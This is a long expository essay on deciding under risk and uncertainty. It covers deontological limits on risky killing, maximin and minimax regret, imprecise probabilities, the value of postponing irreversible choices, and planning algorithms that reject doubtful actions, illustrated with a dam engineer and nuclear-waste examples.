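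A limit on total risk would be even harder for institutions to meet. Suppose that courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.01 per cent, a thousandth of the limit. If each conviction came close to that figure, the total risk of convicting an innocent person would pass 10 per cent with the 1,054th conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a proposal by Hansson that avoids such totals. Under this proposal, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, pedestrians run a risk from delivery vans but also receive deliveries. Whether a risk meets this condition seems a better question for a government to ask than whether its total risk is under 10 per cent, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to shoot a skier.

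Tarsney argues against absolutism by adding up small risks. If a person may take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, then a thousand people may each do so in different places. It seems to follow that one person may do it a thousand times over her life, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or by pressing one master button with the same effect. She then has a 99.996 per cent chance of killing someone, and on average she will kill ten people. It can hardly matter if the risks are linked so that exactly ten will die, or if she knows their names. But then she may kill ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000, which absolutism forbids.

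An absolutist has to reject one of the steps to avoid the conclusion. Tarsney thinks the least bad one to reject is the step that removes the separate buttons and leaves only the master button, which matches his answer about the skiers. People with a less rigid constraint can accept the conclusion, because they already think that saving enough lives can justify a killing.

### Ranking constraints above benefits

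An absolutist could give killing an infinitely negative value instead of setting a limit on the risk. A one-in-a-million risk of killing would then be exactly as bad as a certain killing, because any chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss.

Strict priority, which philosophers call a lexicographic ranking, avoids this. Each act gets two scores, one for keeping the constraint and one for everything else, and the agent compares the second only if the acts tie on the first. A 1 per cent risk of killing is then worse than a 0.5 per cent risk. But she must choose the act with the lowest risk, whatever else is at stake. If driving adds a one-in-a-billion risk of killing someone, she must stay at home, even if she could drive a thousand people to safety.

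Lee-Stronach proposed in 2018 that the agent should first ignore any sufficiently unlikely possibility. If the risks of driving and staying at home are both small enough to ignore, the two options tie, and she may consider their benefits. Barrington objects that what counts as one possibility depends on details that shouldn't matter. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4 per cent chance of going astray, and both ignore possibilities below 0.3 per cent. If it went astray, Boris's missile would hit a building with 100 civilians in it. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, equally likely, with 99 civilians in one and 101 in the other. Each of her two possible disasters has a probability of 0.2 per cent, so she ignores both and may fire, while Boris may not.

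In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar makes the same objection using the example of a firefighter who wants to burn off dry scrub but might lose control of the fire if the weather changes. If he may ignore any possibility less likely than 1 per cent, he could divide the change in weather into so many combinations of wind and temperature that each is below 1 per cent, and so ignore them all.

### Capping the benefits

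An absolutist can also use ordinary expected value if she caps the value of good consequences. Suppose that killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000 and that the benefits of an act are always worth less than 100. A 10 per cent risk of killing has an expected value of −100, so no benefit can justify it, but a large enough benefit can justify a smaller risk. If saving n people is worth 100 × n/(n + 5), for example, saving five is worth 50 and justifies a risk just under 5 per cent. Saving 495 is worth 99 and justifies a risk of almost 9.9 per cent.

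In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach defends the idea that saving a person should count for less because others are saved too, which may seem odd. His example is torturing a child to make everyone else happy. He argues that the moral value of doing good depends on not doing certain kinds of wrong to achieve it, so no number of happy people can outweigh the wrong done to the child.

The case of the two skiers shows a limitation of this defence. With the formula above, saving the first ten people is worth 66.7, and a 6 per cent risk of killing an innocent skier counts 60 against shooting, so you may shoot one skier. Saving the other ten adds only 13.3, and the risk again counts 60 against shooting, so you may not shoot the second. The rule no longer contradicts itself, since it never permits both shots. But under it you must let ten people die because you have already saved ten others,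 and Lee-Stronach's point about tainted benefits doesn't explain why the order should matter. To avoid this, you would have to count benefits from zero at every choice, and then you would again need to say what counts as one choice.

A ceiling also distorts choices that carry no risk of killing anyone. An agent using the same formula would rather save 1,000 people for certain than have a 99 per cent chance of saving a million.

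### Barrington's tests

Barrington compares these models by applying each to Gary, an absolutist about killing, who can stay at home or take one of several cars to work.

| Car | What the right model should imply | Models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Car is quite likely to kill someone | No benefit justifies driving it | None of these |
| Safe Car has a tiny risk of killing someone | Getting to work can justify driving it | Infinite loss; strict priority unless Gary ignores small risks |
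| Nuclear Car is as unlikely to crash as Safe Car, but a crash would launch the world's nuclear weapons | It is much worse than Safe Car | Infinite loss, even if Gary ignores small risks |
| Autonomous Car is like Safe Car but even less likely to kill | It is better than Safe Car | Infinite loss; any model on which Gary ignores small risks |
| Carbon Car costs $1 more than Safe Car and saves one more life | The life matters more than the dollar | Infinite loss; capped benefits |

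The capped model fails the last test when Gary runs a charity and will save five million lives just by turning up. The value of saving lives is then so close to its cap that saving one more is worth less than a dollar.

Barrington's own proposal has two steps. Gary first rules out any act with too much expected wrongdoing, whatever its benefits. He then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value. In this second step, benefits have no cap, and any risk of killing still counts against an act. If a killing counts as −10 million and the limit on expected wrongdoing is −1,000, he may not take more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person. Safe Car's one in a million risk has an expected value of −10, so he may drive it if getting to work is worth more than 10. If Autonomous Car is available, he should take that instead. When some duties outrank others, as when not killing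 comes before saving lives, he applies the first step separately to each rank.

The proposal passes all five tests, but its filter is still a fixed limit. If it excluded risks above 10 per cent, it would allow each shot at the skiers but forbid taking both. It would also forbid an act with a 12 per cent risk but let Gary toss a coin to choose between that act and staying at home, because the coin toss halves the risk. Barrington acknowledges that the proposal violates some standard principles of decision theory, and that Gary would need another rule if the filter excluded all his options.

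### Lazar's alternative

Lazar sets no limit on the risk. He thinks that people who believe in constraints can weigh their reasons for and against an act, and should multiply the strength of each reason by the probability that it applies. A 6 per cent chance of killing an innocent person then gives 6 per cent as much reason against an act as certainty of killing one would. *In dubious battle* (Lazar 2018) considers a limit modelled on proof beyond reasonable doubt and finds the obstacles to it insurmountable.

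Other philosophers, including Tenenbaum in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, reject this kind of multiplication. One reason for doubt, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that if you recklessly endanger someone and she escapes harm by luck, you may still have wronged her, so the result isn't morally the same as if the act had been safe. But in standard decision theory, the value of an outcome doesn't depend on how likely other outcomes were.

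Lazar's answer is that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was that the victim was innocent, because the killer showed the victim more disrespect. This view still multiplies the probability that the victim is innocent by how bad it would be to kill an innocent person, but that badness now depends on the probability. This makes the multiplication less informative, since somebody still has to say how much worse the killing becomes as the risk rises.

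Under his theory, an agent may always do what is best in expectation. She may also do something worse if every better act would either require an unreasonable sacrifice from her or be better only because it benefits her.

### When a safer option may exist

Philosophers designed most of these rules for options whose risks the agent already knows.

Lee-Stronach proves that a rule that judges each act only by its own risk fails when a safer act is available. If an agent must choose between two acts that both exceed the rule's risk limit, the rule forbids both, even if one is less risky and just as beneficial. The rule doesn't require the agent to choose the less wrongful act, a requirement he compares to a necessity condition.

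A further difficulty arises when an option that might carry less risk has not been assessed. In a variant of the dam case, the dam is certain to fail and kill 1,000 people in the town unless the engineer releases water. Releasing it through a side gate has a 6 per cent chance of drowning a camper. She could instead use an old tunnel, where the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 15 per cent. If she checks the tunnel first and then uses the safer route, her overall risk is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5 per cent.

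| Rule | What the engineer should do |
|---|---|
| Forbid every risk | Release no water, because even checking first leaves a risk |
| Forbid only certain harm | Release the water by either route, with no duty to check |
| Limit of 10%, per act or per person | Use the side gate if she likes, with no duty to check |
| Strict priority | Release no water; if she had to release some, check first whatever the cost to the town |
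| Strict priority, ignoring risks below 10% | Use the side gate immediately if checking has any cost at all |
| Capped benefits, with the formula above | Check first unless the delay has more than a 39% chance of losing the town |
| Barrington's two steps, with a 10% limit and a killing counted as ten times worse than failing to save a life | Check first unless the delay has more than a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing the town |

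The capped model gives the camper far too much weight, since it would require the engineer to accept a 39 per cent chance of losing 1,000 people to reduce the risk of killing one person by 2.5 percentage points. Under the fixed limit, he counts for too little because she needn't make even a free telephone call on his behalf. Barrington's two steps give a more sensible answer because checking first is one of the options the engineer compares, and its lower risk counts in its favour even though the side gate is already under the limit. Similarly, Lazar's theory requires her to check first if that is better in expectation, unless doing so would demand too great a personal sacrifice, such as crossing the failing dam.

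A fixed limit can even encourage people to stay ignorant of a risk. On the engineer's present evidence, the tunnel has an average risk of 8 per cent, so she is allowed to use it without checking. If she checks and learns that the risk is 15 per cent, she is no longer allowed to use it. If she preferred the tunnel because it was cheaper to repair, she would therefore have a reason not to check.

Lazar suggests that the relevant probabilities may be those an agent would have after doing the morally appropriate amount of research. The engineer then couldn't rely on the 8 per cent if she ought to have checked it. He notes that this proposal may be circular, since we first need to know how much research is appropriate. She can avoid the circularity by using her present probabilities to decide whether to check, as she did with the upstream release. To do so, she needs some basis for figures such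 as the even chance that the tunnel is safer.

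## Choosing when the probability of harm is unknown

The engineer could decide whether to check the tunnel because she had a rough idea of how likely it was to be safer than the side gate. Sometimes nobody has even that, perhaps because an assessment was inconclusive or nobody has tried anything similar. The agent may then know what an option could do but not how likely each outcome is, and in the worst cases she can't list the possible outcomes.

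### Maximin and minimax regret

Hansson gives the example of choosing among three ways to store nuclear waste. The rock around the waste may stay stable, a geological catastrophe may disturb it, or people may break into the store. Nobody has probabilities for these three states. The values in the table reflect how much radiation would reach people.

| | Stable rock | Geological catastrophe | Human intrusion | Worst value | Greatest regret |
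|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | −1 | −100 | −100 | −100 | 50 |
| Method 2 | 0 | −700 | −900 | −900 | 800 |
| Method 3 | −20 | −50 | −110 | −110 | 20 |

Under the *maximin* rule, an agency chooses the method whose worst value is highest, which is method 1. Under *minimax regret*, it first calculates each method's regret in each state, which is how far the method falls short of the best one in that state. After a geological catastrophe, for example, the best value is −50, so method 1 has a regret of 50. It then chooses the method whose greatest regret is smallest, which is method 3. Both rules suit people who want an acceptable result whatever the true state is. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* warns that people sometimes confuse the two, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases.

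Maximin compares options only by their worst values. Even if method 3 did no harm unless people broke in, the agency would still have to choose method 1, because method 3's worst value of −110 would still be lower than method 1's −100. Hansson describes a compromise that ranks options by a weighted average of their worst and best values. On his table, method 1 still comes first unless the weight on the worst value is below about 1 in 800, and method 3 never comes first.

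Another approach is to give each state the same probability. The averages are then −67 for method 1 and −60 for method 3, so the agency should choose method 3. But the choice depends on how the agency divides up the possibilities. If it splits stable rock into dry, damp and wet states, each with the same values as before, the averages become −40.6 and −44, and it should choose method 1.

*Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection that a rule of rejecting any option that could do serious harm often forbids everything. Failing to cut greenhouse gas emissions may kill many people, but cutting them may also leave many people worse off. The rule would also forbid every option the engineer knows of, since each could do serious harm. Under maximin, she would at least compare their worst cases.

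### An option nobody would choose

Suppose somebody proposes a fourth method for storing the waste. It is worth 40 if the rock stays stable, perhaps because the store also produces useful heat, but −1,000 in either of the other states. The regrets are now as follows.

| | Stable rock | Geological catastrophe | Human intrusion | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 41 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
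| Method 2 | 40 | 650 | 800 | 800 |
| Method 3 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Method 4 | 0 | 950 | 900 | 950 |

Under minimax regret, the agency should now choose method 1 instead of method 3. It would never choose method 4, but method 4 raises the best value achievable in stable rock, where method 3 does badly. Any method that is worth more than 30 in stable rock and disastrous otherwise has the same effect. This switch violates contraction consistency, because removing method 4 makes method 1 impermissible again.

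Minimax regret is therefore a poor rule for an agency that has evaluated only some of its options. An unexamined method could reverse the agency's choice even if that method turned out to be terrible. Someone who preferred method 1 could also get the agency to choose it by proposing a reckless scheme. The agency could discard hopeless methods before calculating regrets, but it would need another rule to identify them. Under maximin, a new option is either chosen itself or leaves the agency's choice unchanged.

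Helgeson describes a planning method with the same weakness. Groves and Lempert compared 24 strategies for supplying water to part of California, using a model with 16 uncertain inputs. They started with the strategy that looked best on official projections and counted it as failing in any simulated future where another strategy beat it by more than a set amount. Adding a twenty-fifth strategy could turn some of the starting strategy's successes into failures, even though the starting strategy would supply the same amount of water.

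### A range of probabilities

People usually know something about the chance of harm. An expert might be sure that it is between 5 and 20 per cent but have no basis for a more exact figure. Decision theorists represent this partial knowledge as the set of all probabilities that fit the evidence, an approach called imprecise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. It is hard to decide what to do when the members disagree.

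Suppose an act brings a benefit of 10 but has a 5 to 20 per cent chance of causing a harm of 100. If the chance is p, the act's expected value is 10 − 100p, which ranges from 5 to −10. Doing nothing is worth 0. The agent may also have a third option, a small improvement certain to be worth 2.

One cautious rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value, across the set of probabilities being considered, is highest. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, which allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the set.

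| Rule | If the options are the act and doing nothing | If the sure 2 is also an option |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expected value | Do nothing, since 0 is more than −10 | Take the sure 2 |
| Levi's rule | Either is allowed: the act is best if p is below 10%, and doing nothing is best if p is above 10% | The act is allowed (best if p is below 8%) and so is the sure 2 (best if p is above 8%), but doing nothing is not |

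With only two options, an agent who does nothing can defend her choice under either rule by pointing out that nobody knows how dangerous the act is. Once the option that guarantees 2 is available, that defense fails, even though she has learned nothing new about the act. So when the probability of harm is unknown, whether inaction is defensible can depend on options she hasn't examined.

Levi's rule still allows the act, which is worrying if the harm would fall on somebody else. But Levi meant the rule only as the first of three tests. Hansson explains that the agent next keeps the allowed options that best preserve her ability to choose among them later. If several remain, she picks the one with the best worst case. If neither the act nor the sure 2 can be postponed, she should therefore take the sure 2.

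Another compromise, which Hansson attributes to Daniel Ellsberg, combines the worst case with a best estimate, weighted by how much the agent trusts that estimate. If her best estimate of p is 7 per cent, the act has an expected value of 3 on that estimate and −10 at worst. She would prefer the act to the sure 2 only if she put more than 92 per cent of the weight on her estimate. Hansson thinks the debate over these rules is unsettled and suggests trying several and comparing the results.

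The agent may not need a precise probability. If the sure 2 is available, she only needs to know whether p is above or below 8 per cent. Helgeson describes how Brown and colleagues used this idea for Boston's reservoirs. They first worked out which combinations of rainfall and temperature would leave the city with less than a 95 per cent chance of meeting demand in a given year. Climate scientists then had to estimate only how likely those conditions were.

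### Where the rules disagree

In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example in which three rules lead to three different verdicts. One option is worth 1 if a hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, a second is worth the reverse, and a third is worth 0.4 either way. The probability of the hypothesis is between 25 and 75 per cent.

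The first two options each have a lowest expected value of 0.25, so under the worst-case rule the agent must take the sure 0.4. Levi's rule excludes the sure 0.4, because under every probability in the set one of the other two options is worth at least 0.5. A rule called maximality excludes an option only if a single other option is better under every probability. No option here is better than another under every probability, so all three are allowed.

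Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, argues that maximality ignores relevant information. He imagines an agent offered two opposite bets on a hypothesis she knows nothing about. Each bet wins 55 or loses 45. Whatever the probability, one of them has an expected value of at least 5, so Levi thinks she shouldn't refuse both. If each bet instead wins 45 or loses 55, refusing both is best when the probability is between 45 and 55 per cent, and Levi would allow it. Maximality allows her to refuse both bets in either version, because neither bet is better than refusing at every probability.

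Levi accepts an odd consequence of his own rule. The chooser may refuse either of the more generous bets if it is the only one available, but if both are available, she must take one. He sees nothing irrational in this, because allowing an option doesn't commit her to thinking it is the best.

The bets are harder to handle if they come one after the other. Suppose that the first wins 15 if a coin of unknown bias lands tails and loses 10 if it lands heads, and that the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. The agent may refuse the first bet and then the second, since each could have a negative expected value. But accepting both would have guaranteed her a profit of 5. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga argued that no rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both, and that probabilities should therefore be precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, other philosophers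 pointed out a rule that does forbid it, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele think refusing both can still be legitimate.

An agency that considers projects one at a time could make the same mistake. One flood barrier might help if the next flood comes from the river and do harm if it comes from the sea, while a second barrier does the opposite. The agency might reject each barrier because nobody knows which flood is more likely, even though building both would certainly help.

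The worst-case rule fits one common attitude to unknown probabilities. Many people would rather bet on a fair coin than on a coin of unknown bias, whichever side they have to bet on. No single probability of heads for the second coin can explain this, because one of its sides must have at least a 50% chance. *Choosing how to choose* shows that worst-case expected value accounts for a similar pattern of preferences, which Ellsberg used to argue that reasonable people can depart from expected utility theory.

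### Whether more evidence helps

An agent with a range of probabilities can still learn enough from a test to settle her choice. Suppose that a test of the act described above is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the act would do harm. If the act passes, the chance of harm falls from between 5 and 20 per cent to between 1.3 and 5.9 per cent, and the act is better than the sure option worth 2 throughout that range. If it fails, the chance rises to between 17 and 50 per cent, and the sure option is better throughout. The test is worth at least 1.4 under every probability in the original range, so she should run it if it costs less than that.

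This doesn't work if she starts by allowing every probability from 0 to 1, because the range will never narrow, however many tests the act passes. Someone who is certain that the act is harmless, or certain that it is harmful, will still be certain after any result, and every opinion in between remains possible too. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this problem belief inertia. One solution, which it attributes to Rinard, is to deny that anyone's opinion ever really allows every probability. The practical lesson for an agency is to rule out at least the most extreme probabilities before it commissions any tests.

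Evidence can make a precise probability imprecise. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, you have no idea whether some claim is true. A friend who knows paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. He writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, with the true sentence on the heads side, then tosses the coin. Before you look, the probability of heads is exactly one half. If you see the claim on top, the coin has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so the probability of heads is now anywhere from 0 to 1. Seeing the denial would have had the same effect.

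Suppose you can bet on the coin, winning 3 if it landed heads and losing 2 otherwise. Before you look, the bet's expected value is 0.5, so you should accept it. After you look, its worst-case expected value is −2, so under the worst-case rule you should refuse it. If you knew this beforehand, you would pay not to look. In standard decision theory, free information is never worth avoiding. White takes the example as evidence against imprecise probabilities. Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that what you saw is relevant to how the coin landed, although you can't tell in which direction. The case is contrived, but it shows that an agent who uses the worst-case rule can't assume that more information will make her choice easier.

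### Harms that nobody has thought of

All these rules require a list of what might happen. Before the first nuclear bomb exploded, its designers worried that it might start a reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Their calculations convinced them that it wouldn't. But as Hansson points out, no calculation could have ruled out a catastrophe they hadn't thought of.

Taking this worry too seriously would also be a mistake. In 1969 *Nature* printed a letter warning scientists not to make polywater, a supposed new form of water that might spread and replace all the natural water on Earth. Scientists soon showed that polywater doesn't exist. If they had heeded the warning, they might never have found out. Almost any act could have unforeseen consequences, and a rise in government officials' pensions might somehow lead to a nuclear war. Hansson lists four signs that an unforeseen harm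 deserves attention:

- **Asymmetry.** One option involves much more uncertainty than another. Not raising pensions might also lead to a war, so the two possibilities give no reason to choose either way. Releasing a new species of earthworm is much less predictable than not releasing it.
- **Novelty.** Nobody has done anything similar. Physicists have worried that a powerful new particle accelerator might create a kind of matter that would absorb the Earth, but particles from space already strike the Earth with as much energy or more.
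- **No limits in space or time.** The effects could spread widely or last a long time, as with a pesticide that doesn't break down.
- **Interference with a complex system in balance.** An ecosystem or an economy may never recover from a large disturbance.

When the signs are present, Hansson advises avoiding the more uncertain options. He thinks it could be reasonable to reject the earthworm even after scientists had answered every specific objection.

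This is good advice when the less uncertain option is also harmless, as it is with the earthworm. The engineer's less uncertain option is the spillway, which leads into a valley that engineers understand well, but using it would destroy a hamlet. Diverting the river into the abandoned quarry would be new and might pollute the groundwater or do something nobody has imagined. Hansson's signs give her a reason to worry about the quarry, but they don't help her decide how much certain harm to accept to avoid using it.

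### Suspending judgement

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people may overlook a possibility because they lack the concepts to describe it, because it has never occurred to them, or because they once thought of it but don't remember it when they decide. The problem is worst for effects in the distant future. Neolithic people, for example, could hardly have asked the right questions about how their choices would affect the twenty-first century.

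Some of this ignorance doesn't seem to matter. Picking up a pen with your left hand might change the weather enough to cause more typhoons over the next thousand years, but so might using your right hand. Hilary Greaves argues that you may treat the two possibilities as equally likely because your evidence about them is the same. She thinks the serious cases are those where the evidence on each side is different and there is no clear way to weigh it.

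According to *The Learning Trap*, a 2026 essay that criticises his argument, Anthony DiGiovanni concludes from this problem that someone who cares equally about everybody, now and in the future, has no reason to prefer one act to another. His reason is that we understand the long-run consequences of our acts too poorly to compare them.

Suppose, for example, a flood barrier will save 100 lives over the next fifty years, but will also affect where people settle and what their governments do for centuries. If reasonable estimates of these later effects range from 1,000 lives lost to 1,500 lives saved, the total effect is between 900 lives lost and 1,600 saved. DiGiovanni thinks one option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every reasonable set of probabilities. By this standard, building the barrier is neither better nor worse than not building it, nor are the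 two equally good.

DiGiovanni argues that assuming the effects nobody has thought of will cancel out would be another precise estimate made without any evidence. We also can't assume that the unknown effects resemble the known ones. We tend to notice possibilities that interest us or that people around us discuss, so the ones we have thought of are a biased sample.

DiGiovanni accepts that people can have other reasons for their choices, such as keeping a promise, and that we can estimate nearby consequences well enough to act on them. An engineer whose job is to protect the town and the hamlet can therefore compare her options by their effects on those places. His argument is a problem for her only if she has to justify her choice by its effects on everyone who will ever live.

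### The third-option challenge

A third option creates a difficulty for DiGiovanni's standard. Suppose nobody has any idea whether a claim is true, so its probability could be anything from below 1 per cent to above 99 per cent. One bet saves 100 people if the claim is true, another saves 100 people if it is false, and the third option saves one person for certain. The first bet saves fewer than one person on average if the probability is below 1 per cent, and so does the second if it is above 99 per cent. Neither bet does better than the third option under every probability, so by DiGiovanni's standard neither is better than saving one person.

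Saving only one person still seems wrong. Under every probability, at least one of the bets saves 50 or more people on average. You could also toss a fair coin to choose between the bets, which would save 50 people on average whatever the probability was. By DiGiovanni's standard, tossing the coin is better than saving one person. Under standard mathematical assumptions, any option that isn't best under any probability is worse than some random mixture of the others. So people can rule out many options even if they know very little.

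A defender of suspended judgement has two good replies. First, you would need to commit yourself before the coin lands, because after that you have to take one particular bet and no longer have a reason to prefer it to saving one person. Second, it is hard to show that a real option is never best. An option is ruled out only if it is always worse than some other. A $5.00 gift to a charity need not be ruled out just because nothing could convince you that it was better than both $4.99 and $5.01, since it might do exactly as much good as either.

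The challenge also raises the question of whether an option you can't identify can make another one wrong. Suppose you are choosing between A and B, and neither is better under every probability. You remember once thinking of a third option that was better than B under every probability, though not better than A, but you have forgotten what it was. If you can't recover the third option, you can't take it, and B is no worse compared with A than it was before, though many people would feel that choosing B is now wrong. The memory is better understood as a reason to look through your notes before choosing, just as the engineer, knowing that a gentler option probably exists, has a reason to look for it.

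### The agent that never acted

*The Learning Trap* simulates agents with imprecise probabilities. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code for a competition, and the person who submitted it reproduced the results. In the first simulation, an agent makes 500 choices among ten projects and a safe option worth 0. About half the projects do harm. Each time the agent carries out a project, it gets a rough indication of how good it is.

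| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Uses precise probabilities and updates them | 661 |
| Free-picker | Has a range of probabilities and picks at random among the options that no other option beats throughout the range | 670 |
| Defaulter | Has the same range, but takes the safe option unless a project has a positive expected value throughout it | 0 |

In 300 runs, the defaulter never carried out a project, because every project might have been harmful, so it never learned which ones were good. The free-picker began with eleven options that it couldn't rule out and had fewer than two left, on average, after 100 choices. The difference between its total and the Bayesian's could be due to chance.

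The 300 runs add little to the argument, since the defaulter's rule guarantees that it will never start. The free-picker is more informative, because it had the same imprecise probabilities as the defaulter but did as well as the Bayesian. The defaulter did worse because it treated doubt as a reason to do nothing. DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended this policy. In his view, doing nothing is just as hard to compare with the other options as they are with one another.

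The free-picker succeeded because it could see the results of its choices. In a second simulation, agents made a single choice and never learned how it turned out. Acting on a best guess then did no better than tossing a coin, and the essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases.

The essay's third model is simple enough to solve with algebra. An agent can stay with a familiar activity worth 1 per period, or try an unfamiliar one. With probability p, the unfamiliar activity is worth 2 per period. Otherwise it does harm c once, and the agent goes back to the familiar activity. Over T periods, trying it is better on average if

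p > (c + 1) / (T + c + 1)

If the harm is 50, p must be above 84 per cent to justify trying the activity when there are 10 periods, but only above 9 per cent when there are 500. An agent that can only place p between 15 and 90 per cent should therefore try the activity if it has 500 periods left. Trying is the better choice at every probability in that range, so DiGiovanni's standard supports it too.

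DiGiovanni objects that we don't know how long we will have to benefit from what we learn, and that we may discover some new considerations without discovering all the ones that matter. The size of the harm is at least as important. If c is 5,000 instead of 50, p must be above 91 per cent even with 500 periods. The free-picker could reasonably experiment because each harmful project did limited damage and it could stop at any time. An agency that experimented this way with dams would be endangering the people who live below them in order to learn.

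### Keeping the choice open

An agent who doesn't know enough to choose can sometimes avoid a final choice. Hansson describes three ways to deal with an unfinished list of options, again using nuclear waste as the example. With *closure*, the agency picks one of the known methods and buries the waste for good. With *active postponement*, it keeps the waste in temporary storage while it looks for a better method. With *semi-closure*, it buries the waste so that people can retrieve it later, and it keeps looking for a better method. Putting off the decision without looking for a better method is *passive postponement*.

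Hansson suggests five questions for choosing among the three. For the engineer, semi-closure might mean releasing a small amount of water, which would flood some fields and slow the rise of the water without destroying the hamlet.

| Question | A "yes" counts against | The engineer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do all the available options have serious drawbacks? | Closure | Yes |
| Does the problem get worse with time? | Active postponement | Yes, the dam is more likely to fail with every hour |
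| Is the best reversible option much worse than the best option overall? | Semi-closure | Not if the small release buys enough time |
| Is it costly to search for new options? | Active postponement and semi-closure | Only because it takes time |
| Might the search never happen? | Semi-closure, and especially active postponement | Not during an emergency, but quite possibly if the danger were years away |

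These answers favour the small release, if it works. The last question matters most for organisations, since an agency can promise to keep looking and then lose interest once the pressure eases. Helgeson describes a planning method that makes this less likely, in which planners decide in advance what will prompt a change. In one example, managers of Amsterdam's Schiphol airport would monitor emissions from the planes that use it, and would raise landing fees for the more polluting ones if emissions rose by more than 10 per cent.

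Postponing a decision also has a value that can be calculated. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses this value for development that permanently changes the natural environment, and Henry published similar work the same year. The OECD calls it quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

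Suppose that an irreversible project would bring a gain of 20 and do harm of either 0 or 30, with equal probability. Going ahead now is worth 20 − 15 = 5 on average, so on a simple calculation it should go ahead. But suppose that the agency could wait a year and find out how harmful the project would be, and that the late start would reduce the gain by 2. It would then go ahead only if the project was harmless, so waiting is worth

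0.5 × (20 − 2) + 0.5 × 0 = 9

If the agency had to pay the 2 regardless of what it learned, waiting would be worth 8, still more than 5. If it waited and learned nothing, the project would be worth only 3, so information accounts for 6 of the 9.

*Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* quotes Arrow and Fisher, who say that we should reduce the expected benefits of an irreversible decision to allow for the options it destroys. The agency gains 5 by going ahead now but gives up the option of waiting, which is worth 9, so it loses 4 overall.

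The value of waiting depends on how much the possible harms differ. If the harm were either 10 or 20, the average would still be 15 and going ahead now would still be worth 5, but waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 8 = 4. *Volatile hiring* makes the same point about business investment, where greater uncertainty about a later return, with the same average, raises the value of waiting but doesn't change the value of committing now.

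The agency doesn't need to know that the chances are equal. If the chance of harm is q, going ahead now is worth 20 − 30q and waiting is worth 18(1 − q), so waiting is better whenever q is above one in six. Waiting is most useful when the agency knows too little about q to choose between going ahead now and abandoning the project, but enough to know that waiting is better than either. This would be the case if it knew only that q was between 20 and 80 per cent.

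Waiting helps only if the agent learns something in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive whether or not the development went ahead. If the only way to discover the harm is to start the project, the agency learns nothing by waiting and should prefer to go ahead now. It might do better still with a trial one-tenth the size, which would bring a gain of 2 and do harm of 0 or 3. If the trial showed whether the rest was safe, the plan would be worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (2 − 3) = 9.5, before subtracting anything for delaying the rest. The defaulter in *The Learning Trap* needed a trial like this, small enough that a bad result would do little damage.

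Delay can also cause irreversible harm. *Investing in climate change adaptation and mitigation* gives a reason to wait until we know more, because money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered. It also gives a reason to act early, because greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere and may do permanent damage. In the agency example, waiting is worth 9 and going ahead now is worth 5. If waiting a year also carried a separate chance of losing 100, the agency should wait only if that chance was below 4 per cent. The engineer can't settle her choice by preferring whatever is reversible, because neither the hamlet nor the town can be rebuilt as it was.

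## Planning algorithms that reject an action or ask for help

A program that controls a dam's gates, like the engineer, may be unable to predict whether releasing water will do harm. It can't improvise as she can, so its designers have to decide beforehand what it should do then. It could reject the doubtful action, ask someone for help, or compare many actions and take the one with the lowest estimated risk. Computer scientists have studied each approach, mostly for AI systems and automated vehicles.

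### Judging an action by the worst plausible hypothesis

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee of wise people who each have a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the evidence and one is true, but nobody knows which. If the committee decides by majority vote, the majority may overrule the one member who correctly predicts a disaster. If it always accepts the highest estimate of harm, it can never underestimate the danger. But if anyone could join, the committee would never approve anything, so it should admit only people whose theories are plausible enough.

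The program gives each hypothesis a prior probability, updates these probabilities as evidence comes in, and ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable. It keeps a hypothesis if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The program rejects an action if the action's chance of harm exceeds a set limit under any hypothesis it has kept.

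Suppose the dam's control program is considering a release and has three hypotheses about the riverbed.

| Riverbed | Probability | Chance that the release does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | 0.6 | 1% |
| Loose in places | 0.3 | 2% |
| Undermined | 0.1 | 50% |

If α is 0.2, the program drops the last hypothesis, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1). The highest remaining estimate of harm is 2 per cent, which is below the limit of 10 per cent, so the program allows the release. If α is 0.05, it keeps all three hypotheses and rejects the release. A program that averaged the three would estimate a 6.2 per cent chance of harm and allow the release.

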